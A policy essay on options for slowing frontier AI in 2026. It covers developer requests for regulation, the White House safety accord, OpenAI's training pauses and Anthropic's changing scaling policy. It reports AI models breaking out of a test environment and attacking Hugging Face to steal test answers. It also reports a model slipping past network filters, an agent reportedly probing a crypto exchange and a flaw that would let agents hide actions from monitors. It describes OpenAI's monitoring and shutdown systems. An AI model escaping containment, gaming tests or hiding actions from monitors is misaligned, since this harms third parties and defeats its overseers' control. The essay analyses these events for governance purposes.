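# Policy options for slowing advanced AI when developers ask for regulation and governments do not act

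## What the developers asked for and how Washington answered

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies, called frontier developers, can afford to train one. In the United States, they are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Between June and September 2026, the heads of several of these companies asked the US government for binding rules on their own products, and for a way to slow the whole field if models advanced faster than the research on controlling them. Congress passed no such law. President Donald Trump first dismissed the idea, then accepted voluntary pledges instead at the end of September.

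Two technical fears lay behind the requests. One was misalignment, in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The fault may stay hidden until the model is more capable or has more freedom to act. The other was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human involvement, each perhaps sooner than the last. The AI researcher David Krueger told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the two together are worse than either alone. He called it "insane" to hand control to a system that is not clearly aligned.

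### How a frontier model is made

A developer first buys or rents specialised processors, most of them designed by Nvidia, and links tens or hundreds of thousands of them in data centres. Advanced chips are scarce and expensive, and a large data centre needs land, a grid connection and years of planning. A government that wants to slow AI from outside can therefore count or withhold some of these resources.

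Training uses the hardware to produce a model, which is essentially a huge file of adjustable numbers called weights. The chips process a vast body of text, code and images while a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. More training follows, much of it by trial and reward, until the model can answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Engineers measure this computing work, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest training runs take more than 10^26 of them. A run lasts weeks or months. The developer can stop it at any point, and an outsider could in principle detect it from the chips and electricity it uses.

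Staff then test the new model, in a stage the public seldom sees, and use it, much of the time to write code and run experiments for the next model. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that its Claude models were already writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase, as Nolan reported. Some models never leave this stage. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment, reached the open internet and attacked the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. One of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that took effect only at release would not have covered it.

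Release is the last stage. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which it can later withdraw. Anthropic, for example, suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with federal export controls, and then restored them. A developer can instead publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall the copies.

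### Forms of restraint

People who argue about "slowing AI" often have different things in mind, and the differences decide which of these stages a measure touches.

A pause is a temporary halt to specified training, research or release. It needs an end date or a condition for restarting, because without one it comes close to a ban. Pacing means deliberately keeping frontier progress slower than competition would make it, without necessarily stopping it. For example, a developer could space out its training runs or move staff and chips from capabilities to safety research.

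A release gate bars developers from releasing a model until it has passed a review. Training and internal use can continue in the meantime, so the gate protects customers and the public from a finished product but does little about a dangerous prototype. A compute cap limits the FLOP that a developer may spend, on one training run or over a period. It acts earlier, on training itself, and FLOP are easier to measure than danger. But researchers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same compute, so a fixed cap becomes less restrictive over time. A ban prohibits a class of system or activity with no end date. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, wants both a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

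### The calls for restraint

As 2026 began, the federal government was moving to limit AI regulation. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order to limit state AI laws. In March 2026, FedScoop reported, the White House published a legislative framework that combined light federal rules with preemption, meaning that federal law would displace state law.

In June Anthropic published its research on recursive self-improvement and argued that the world had no tools for deliberately pacing it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal agency, patterned on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a model's release. Sam Altman of OpenAI, writing in the *Financial Times*, preferred an American-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

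Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, followed in July with a plan for an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, whose reviews would start as voluntary and could become a requirement for selling a model. His rivals Altman and Musk praised it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described this as the first time the three chief executives had agreed in writing on a diagnosis and on similar remedies. It also reported critics' worry about regulatory capture, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and technical staff that certification requires, unlike start-ups and open-source projects.

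None of the three plans was mainly about speed. Staff at the companies raised that subject on 28 July, a few days after the news of the Hugging Face breach, in a public statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, which is only a few sentences long. The signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They say society may need "the option to buy time", but each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Their only request is that the US government support an international effort to build the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

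The signers ask for the ability to slow AI development later. They do not ask any company to pause now, and they do not specify a speed limit, a trigger or an agency. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a newsletter essay that reprints and endorses the statement, thezvi attributes the long list of signers to this restraint, since researchers could sign without believing it was already time to slow down.

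*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the site from the first day, lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic supplied 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The count rose to 1,224 a day later and had reached 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it at the start of August. The signatories were a small share of the workforce. One tally from the first evening, using headcounts from LinkedIn, put them at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. People took notice because some of the signatories were so senior. They included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. Nobody prominent from xAI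 signed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman told reporters at the Capitol that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The signers did not all support the same policy. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes conflicting comments that they left on the site. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, preferred that the laboratories design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take but hoped they would stay limited in scope. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he considered it better to have a plan than to panic. Micah Carroll of OpenAI,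 by contrast, wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban.

Some outside critics also wanted the statement to go much further. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, complained that the statement was "softpedaling". He said experts disagree over whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that engineers who disagreed in that way about a bridge would close it at once. He and thezvi disagree mostly about tactics, in particular how much plainness is worth giving up to get more signatories.

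By late summer the warnings had grown blunter. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it described as a generational leap, and within days Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned of AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread beyond human control. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* collected these statements and included a reason to discount them from Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, who said technology companies have long said one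 thing while their lobbyists do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts against mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts. By mid-September the chief executives were also publicly backing a coordinated slowdown.

### The answer from the White House and Congress

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already replied in the week of Coxon's resignation, saying "We can't pause" because China would not. Trump went further on 14 September, calling the efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy", the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported the same day that he said the country needed no guardrails beyond a "SMART PRESIDENT". In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) traced the refusal to Trump's view that AI is a contest with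 China and that light regulation helps America win it. Trump and his allies also thought the developers' alarm was overblown or self-serving.

Congressional leaders showed no urgency either. House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House, and the House was due to recess from the end of that week until early November for the midterm elections. A group of Democrats asked Johnson to keep members in Washington until they had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), but no such law passed.

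Party divisions explain only part of Washington's response. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had opened a Senate investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and members of both parties told the Associated Press that more guardrails were necessary. But Congress has a poor record with the technology industry. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little followed. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Republican Senator Rick Scott asked why anyone expected action on AI from a body that could not pass a budget.

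Two weeks later the White House changed its approach, but not its view of legislation. On 29 September Trump met the industry's leaders, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with him. The companies promised internal controls on what their models can do and how they behave, evaluation by outsiders, and review by an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that Trump still opposed a federal statute, while Johnson described consensus in the House as "elusive". Amodei told reporters that the accord was "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,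 noted that the text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for firmer rules.

Democrats then won both the House and the Senate in the elections of 3 November. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) gave an early count of 220 House seats and 53 Senate seats, two of them held by independents, with results still to come. They take control when the 120th Congress meets in January 2027. The first effect will probably be more hearings and demands for documents, which WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised clients to prepare for. Legislation is harder because most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump keeps his veto, which Congress can override only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

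Some members of Congress are preparing anyway. Two House Democrats and a Republican are starting a caucus on AI safety, and Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants a joint congressional committee like the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. It also quotes Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, who doubts that Congress will ever "bite the hand that feeds it" and expects the industry to write its own rules.

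As of early December the White House is still working through the accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs a task force on it, which met the six companies on 3 December and published dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by the same day the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Since mid-September the administration has gone from denying the need for guardrails to setting dates for some, but it has not acted on the developers' requests for a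 binding rule and a means of slowing the field.

### Five questions for any restraint

Measures that share a name can work very differently. Five questions bring the differences out, and the accord makes a convenient first case.

1. What is stopped? A measure may halt training, research, internal use or release, or it may only oblige someone to report. The accord stops nothing. It adds monitoring and audits to work that continues.

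2. Who decides? The choice may lie with a company's own managers, with an agency or a court, or with several governments together. Under the accord each company runs its own controls and its own board committee judges the result, although the task force sets the calendar.

3. How is a breach detected? Outsiders can see a release, but they may never learn of a training run or of an internal model at work. The accord relies on an auditor whom the company itself selects and pays.

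4. What sanction follows? A fine, a corrective order (a binding instruction to fix a specified risk) or the loss of chips would each change a developer's calculation by a different amount. The White House announced no penalty for breaking the accord. There may be some indirect risk, since WilmerHale advises companies to check that voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

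5. How soon could it start? The accord's first deadline falls on 31 December 2026. A new federal statute would have to wait at least until the next Congress sits in January, unless the outgoing one acts in its last weeks.

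## Pauses and stopping rules that companies set for themselves

OpenAI stopped part of its frontier training twice in 2026, and no government ordered it to. Both pauses came after a model got out of its test environment. OpenAI published enough about the pauses to answer most of the five questions, though news reports have confused some of the dates.

### The summer pause

The July attack on Hugging Face led to the first pause. An internal service that the agents had misused broke down on 4 July, and OpenAI's staff opened a security incident the next day, according to a company report summarised in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates the discovery of the attack on Hugging Face itself to 20 July. A second trigger came on 7 August, when OpenAI concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might reach "Critical", the top level of hacking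 ability in its safety framework.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes three separate pauses. Immediately after the incident, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever a job could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then cleared the other jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Finally, it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold with no end date, and that run was still on hold when the announcement appeared.

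The public learned of the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended. OpenAI never said when it began, as TechSpot noted at the time. Kahn dates the start to late July, which fits the company's description of "the past several weeks".

OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests, partly to collect evidence about how the larger run would behave. Some Astra training continued because it already met the new security standard, but a significant number of Astra jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them to safer environments, starting with safety and alignment research. The announcement did not restrict models already on sale.

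To restart a job, staff had to isolate it more strictly from the internet and OpenAI's other systems. They also had to monitor every training run and test in which a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, used tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

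OpenAI also required "more evidence of alignment" before the largest run, but did not say how much would be enough. Such evidence is also hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) cited research, some of it from Anthropic, in which a model's written reasoning did not always match what drove its behaviour. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew of the problem and had designed its training to make such concealment less likely.

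The August statement does not say who ordered the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Sam Altman presented the pause as the company keeping its word, since OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety work.

### The September pause

On 20 September, a research model being trained on an information-search task found a gap in the network filters and sent questions to a chatbot on the public internet. This did little harm in itself, but the environment should have been offline, and OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening it.

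Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the alert had the highest priority, staff exceeded the 30-minute limit in OpenAI's August rule by about two hours.

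This halt was broader than the first. It covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools, but not less capable models. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for recursive self-improvement, wrote that all inference for the most capable models had stopped, meaning that they were not being run at all. Around the same time, OpenAI also halted the roll-out of a new model, a decision discussed in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

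OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September and said it would resume training only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system again to look for others. Teams of AI agents did much of this testing by trying to break out, and they found flaws that nobody at the company had known about. Engineers fixed those flaws and blocked internet access at two independent layers. Training resumed on 1 October after an eleven-day stop. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) did not appear until 23 October, so its headline could suggest a stop of more than a month. OpenAI did not resume training the model that had reached the chatbot, and planned to train a replacement from scratch with more alignment work.

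Later changes dealt with the failed shutdown. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes research, use by staff and public release as separate stages, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. A central system called the Control Room can now cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. 日本時事新聞 explains that output from frontier research jobs also stops if the Control Room fails.

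These are real improvements in a company's ability to stop, but they do not settle when it should stop. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published three days before training resumed, partly addresses that question. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power already use. OpenAI calls this ideal aspirational and admits that it cannot yet match the rigour of those industries.

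### How a safety framework is meant to work

Developers use safety frameworks to try to decide such questions in advance. The developer picks a dangerous ability and sets a capability threshold, the level of that ability at which a model needs certain safeguards, such as stronger protection against theft of its weights or filters that block dangerous requests. Staff test new models against the threshold. If a model reaches it and the safeguards are missing, the developer must hold the model back until they are in place, which is the only step in the process that slows anything.

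Stopping rules depend on tests to catch the danger in time, and tests sometimes miss it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks. Tests before its internal release missed failures that became visible only once a limited number of employees were using it. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, and then restored internal access with additional monitoring.

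OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds, "High" and "Critical". The company will not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company intends to release it. Where the company has not yet specified Critical safeguards for a danger, the 2025 version also calls for a halt to development until it has. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

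Astra was the first model to reach the upper threshold, Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that with suitable tools and access the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human direction. By then OpenAI had paused some of its training, tightened security and begun monitoring all use of the model with tools. It released Astra soon afterwards. The framework therefore delayed some of the work on a valuable product. But OpenAI itself judged the safeguards sufficient, and it never stopped training completely.

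OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses similar thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. Before a model that has reached one goes on general release, staff must write a safety case and a corporate governance body must find it adequate. The September 2025 version extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The framework requires no such approval for training, so OpenAI's rule for Critical models applies earlier. Google has also described its security measures as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that one company's precautions achieve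 much less if others do not take them.

### Anthropic's changing promise

Anthropic made the clearest promise to stop. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with required security and deployment measures at each level. Anthropic said it would temporarily pause training of more powerful models if its models advanced faster than its ability to meet those measures. The commitment did not depend on what other companies were doing.

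Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, keeping the duty to stop but loosening it. The company could use interim measures if they gave the same assurance as the required ones. Otherwise, it had to restrict the model or pause training. Under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another company passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

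In May 2025 the company narrowed its security standard to exclude some attacks by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its third safety level. One can defend the change as a more realistic description of what the security team could do, but the timing was awkward because the company was about to have to meet the standard.

Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, removed the central promise to hold back training whenever Anthropic could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The policy still requires the company to assess and report risks, and it adds regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders judged both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. While Anthropic is roughly level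 with OpenAI and Google, the first condition may seldom be met, no matter how serious the risk becomes.

Anthropic's argument was that stopping alone would not make anyone safer if less careful developers carried on. It is a serious argument, because a model that a rival builds two months later can do the same damage. But it turns a promise about Anthropic's own conduct into one that depends mainly on its competitors, and an outsider cannot easily tell when the conditions apply. (The joint proposal of September 2026 takes up this problem directly.)

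On 14 August 2026, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic applied its new policy and said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported 19 unsanctioned actions by models during cyber tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. By 2 September, Fortune (2026) had reported recent training pauses at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and both had agreed to an outside review of their incidents by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic therefore paused some training when its unconditional promise to do so was no longer in force, so the pause seems to have depended less on the written rule than one might expect.

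### The record on earlier promises

Before these frameworks, governments obtained commitments from AI companies. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments at the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments included security testing before release, protection of model weights, labels for AI-generated content, public reporting and research on social harms, but none required a company to stop training.

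In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. Protection of model weights had the lowest average score, 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

The study measured public evidence, so a company could score low while guarding its weights well, and security teams have decent reasons not to publish their methods. But outsiders can't tell such a company from one that has done nothing, so the low score still shows that the promise was flawed, because nobody outside the company could check whether it was kept.

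At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would decide for itself which risks were intolerable and say so publicly. If it could not keep a model's risks below that threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. This is the broadest promise to stop that the industry has made.

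Compliance was uneven, though the largest Western developers did publish frameworks. xAI had only a draft ready for Paris, missed its own three-month deadline for finishing it, and published a final version in August 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, some weeks before the accompanying safety documentation, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the Seoul pledge. OpenAI (2025) wrote its own account of keeping its promises for the Paris summit, citing a high-level description of the security of its research supercomputers, tests in which specialists try to break into its systems, and rewards for people who report flaws. That account may have been accurate in February 2025, but OpenAI's agents escaped from the company's research systems seventeen months later.

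In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute also gave AI companies low grades. The best overall grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. These grades involve a lot of judgment by a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger limits on AI.

Direct inspection, which the White House list lacked, gives better evidence because it tests whether a safeguard works and not merely whether the company has described one. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review in 2026. Reuters reported that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but they had not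 verified the fixes.

### Can a company bind itself?

An obvious objection to self-imposed rules is that companies can rewrite them. Anthropic has publicly done so more than once. Just as Astra neared the top threshold, OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connects this with the breach. The staff who apply a rule can also change. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the attack. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

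A rewrite can also make a rule stricter. OpenAI's old framework focused on what a model could do and the safeguards required at each level. The August changes extended monitoring across training and required more evidence of good behaviour before the largest run. If the company had been unable to amend its framework, it would have been left with the weaker version. But outsiders have no say in whether the next revision will be stricter or weaker. Legal requirements may address part of this problem. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers practices tied to legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework covers the company's own approach, including where it goes beyond the law.

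Defenders of self-imposed pauses can make a stronger argument by pointing to OpenAI's pauses in July and September, which required no new statute. OpenAI's staff knew which jobs were dangerous, had the authority to halt them, and could tell a security fix from a cosmetic one. An agency would have struggled to do the same within days. Even critics of the company should probably count this as evidence that voluntary pauses can happen even when they are very expensive and delay frontier research, as OpenAI reported these were and did.

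I would not stretch the evidence much further, though.

The summer pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were both short, and both came after a model had already escaped. Most of the conditions for restarting concerned containment, which engineers can repair in days. Only the hold on the largest training run was tied to alignment, a harder problem. Fortune reported that Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on X, wondered whether the pauses were a success for the "Pacing the Frontier" statement and hoped that next time the companies would act before losing control of anything.

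Outsiders also depended on OpenAI for nearly everything they knew. They learned of the first two-week pause after it had ended and of the second pause on its sixth day. Even then, their information may have been incomplete. Transluce, an independent research firm, found signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to break into a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI had not answered questions about it when Kahn wrote. If OpenAI had restarted early, no outside body would have been able to notice, and OpenAI would have faced no penalty.

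### Boards, trustees and shareholders

A company's board is the natural body to enforce a pause that management opposes. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a model's release. The committee's role is therefore more than advisory, and the attorney general has some reason to take an interest if the company ignores it. However, the power as described concerns release, and the dangerous models of July and September were still in research.

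OpenAI's history also suggests that a committee's power to stop a major training run may be hard to use. In November 2023 the company's board dismissed Altman, but he returned within five days, after more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave. That dispute was not about a pause, but a committee that wanted to stop a run would face the same staff, along with investors who had paid for the chips.

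Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of its directors. The trustees cannot order engineers to stop a training run, but they can choose directors who would and replace directors who refuse. That process is slow, and a danger may develop in hours. The trust also does not prevent changes to the stopping rule. The board approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company dropped its 2023 promise while the trust was in place.

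Public shareholders look like the weakest enforcers of these rules. In August, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, Axios observed that their different approaches to safety could lead them to release models on different schedules. Anthropic completed its listing in November. The trust elects most of Anthropic's board, so outside investors cannot vote in directors who favour a pause. The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold special shares that let them outvote all other shareholders. Most investors would also lose money from a long delay, at least in the short run.

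If a listed developer promised to halt under stated conditions and then secretly carried on, shareholders might sue it for misleading them. Such a suit would come after the breach and would compensate investors, not the public. The risk of a suit could also lead companies to make promises so vague that nobody could prove a breach.

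## The September 2026 proposal for a joint slowdown

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. In June it made a conditional offer in *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They wrote that they expected Anthropic "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way that everyone could verify.

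The wording leaves Anthropic plenty of room. It states an expectation and not a duty, and it applies only once somebody has built a way for developers around the world to check on each other, which nobody has. A writer in Lawfare still took it seriously, as a market leader's public statement that it would halt its most lucrative products if its competitors verifiably halted theirs. (Whether antitrust law allows such a pact is a separate problem.)

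Favaro and Clark supported their case for having the option of a slowdown with measurements of Anthropic's work. By May 2026, with Claude writing most of the code, a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although they concede that this overstates the productivity gain. Anthropic also gives each new model a small training program and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

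Claude was weaker at deciding what to research. Anthropic asked models for a better next step at 129 moments when its researchers had gone down a wrong path. Another Claude model, acting as judge, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. When the researchers had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The figures are good evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, but not that it could run the process alone.

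Favaro and Clark wrote that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in front. A joint pause would avoid this, but it depends on trust between rivals, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and anyone who continued in secret could take the lead.

The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, thought the idea hopeless. It argued that even if the parties could reliably detect cheating, they could not make a large and powerful government stop, and that a pause that did work would require systematic surveillance of computing worldwide. This is a strong objection to a global pause, but it has less force against a pause among American companies, because they are all subject to one government that could punish them.

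Fortune (2026) reported in June that some observers suspected Anthropic of stirring up hype, and noted that the essay came shortly before what could be one of the largest technology listings in history.

### Amodei's essay of 12 September

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on developers to start slowing the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He had previously described a slowdown as an option to prepare for later. He gave two reasons for starting now. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of agents had pursued targets nobody had given them in the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could use a network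 of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Under his proposal, model training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Progress would "still seem fast". He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent the time on alignment. His outline calls for "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" but gives no figure for them, so it is unclear from the outline how much any particular company would slow down.

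The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access to the company, similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else and asked governments to require it of other developers.

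Amodei argued for the evaluators partly by admitting a weakness in Anthropic's own reporting. The company's published reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, but he said "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator working on site can look for what the company left out.

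In the second step, the joint slowdown, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify it.

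Anthropic also asked government for measures beyond pacing. Sarah Heck, its head of public policy, called for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to countries such as China and for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and include a power to block unsafe ones. Berkowitz (2026) reported both requests on the day of the essay in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

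### What the other companies agreed to

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories, which rarely agree, all replied by endorsing a slower pace within a nine-hour span.

The company leaders made different commitments. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but did not commit xAI to any specific measure. Anthropic is also a large customer for his data centres. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, also agreed on the need for a slower pace. Access for evaluators was therefore the only concrete measure that two of the companies shared, and it makes a slowdown easier to check but does not itself slow development.

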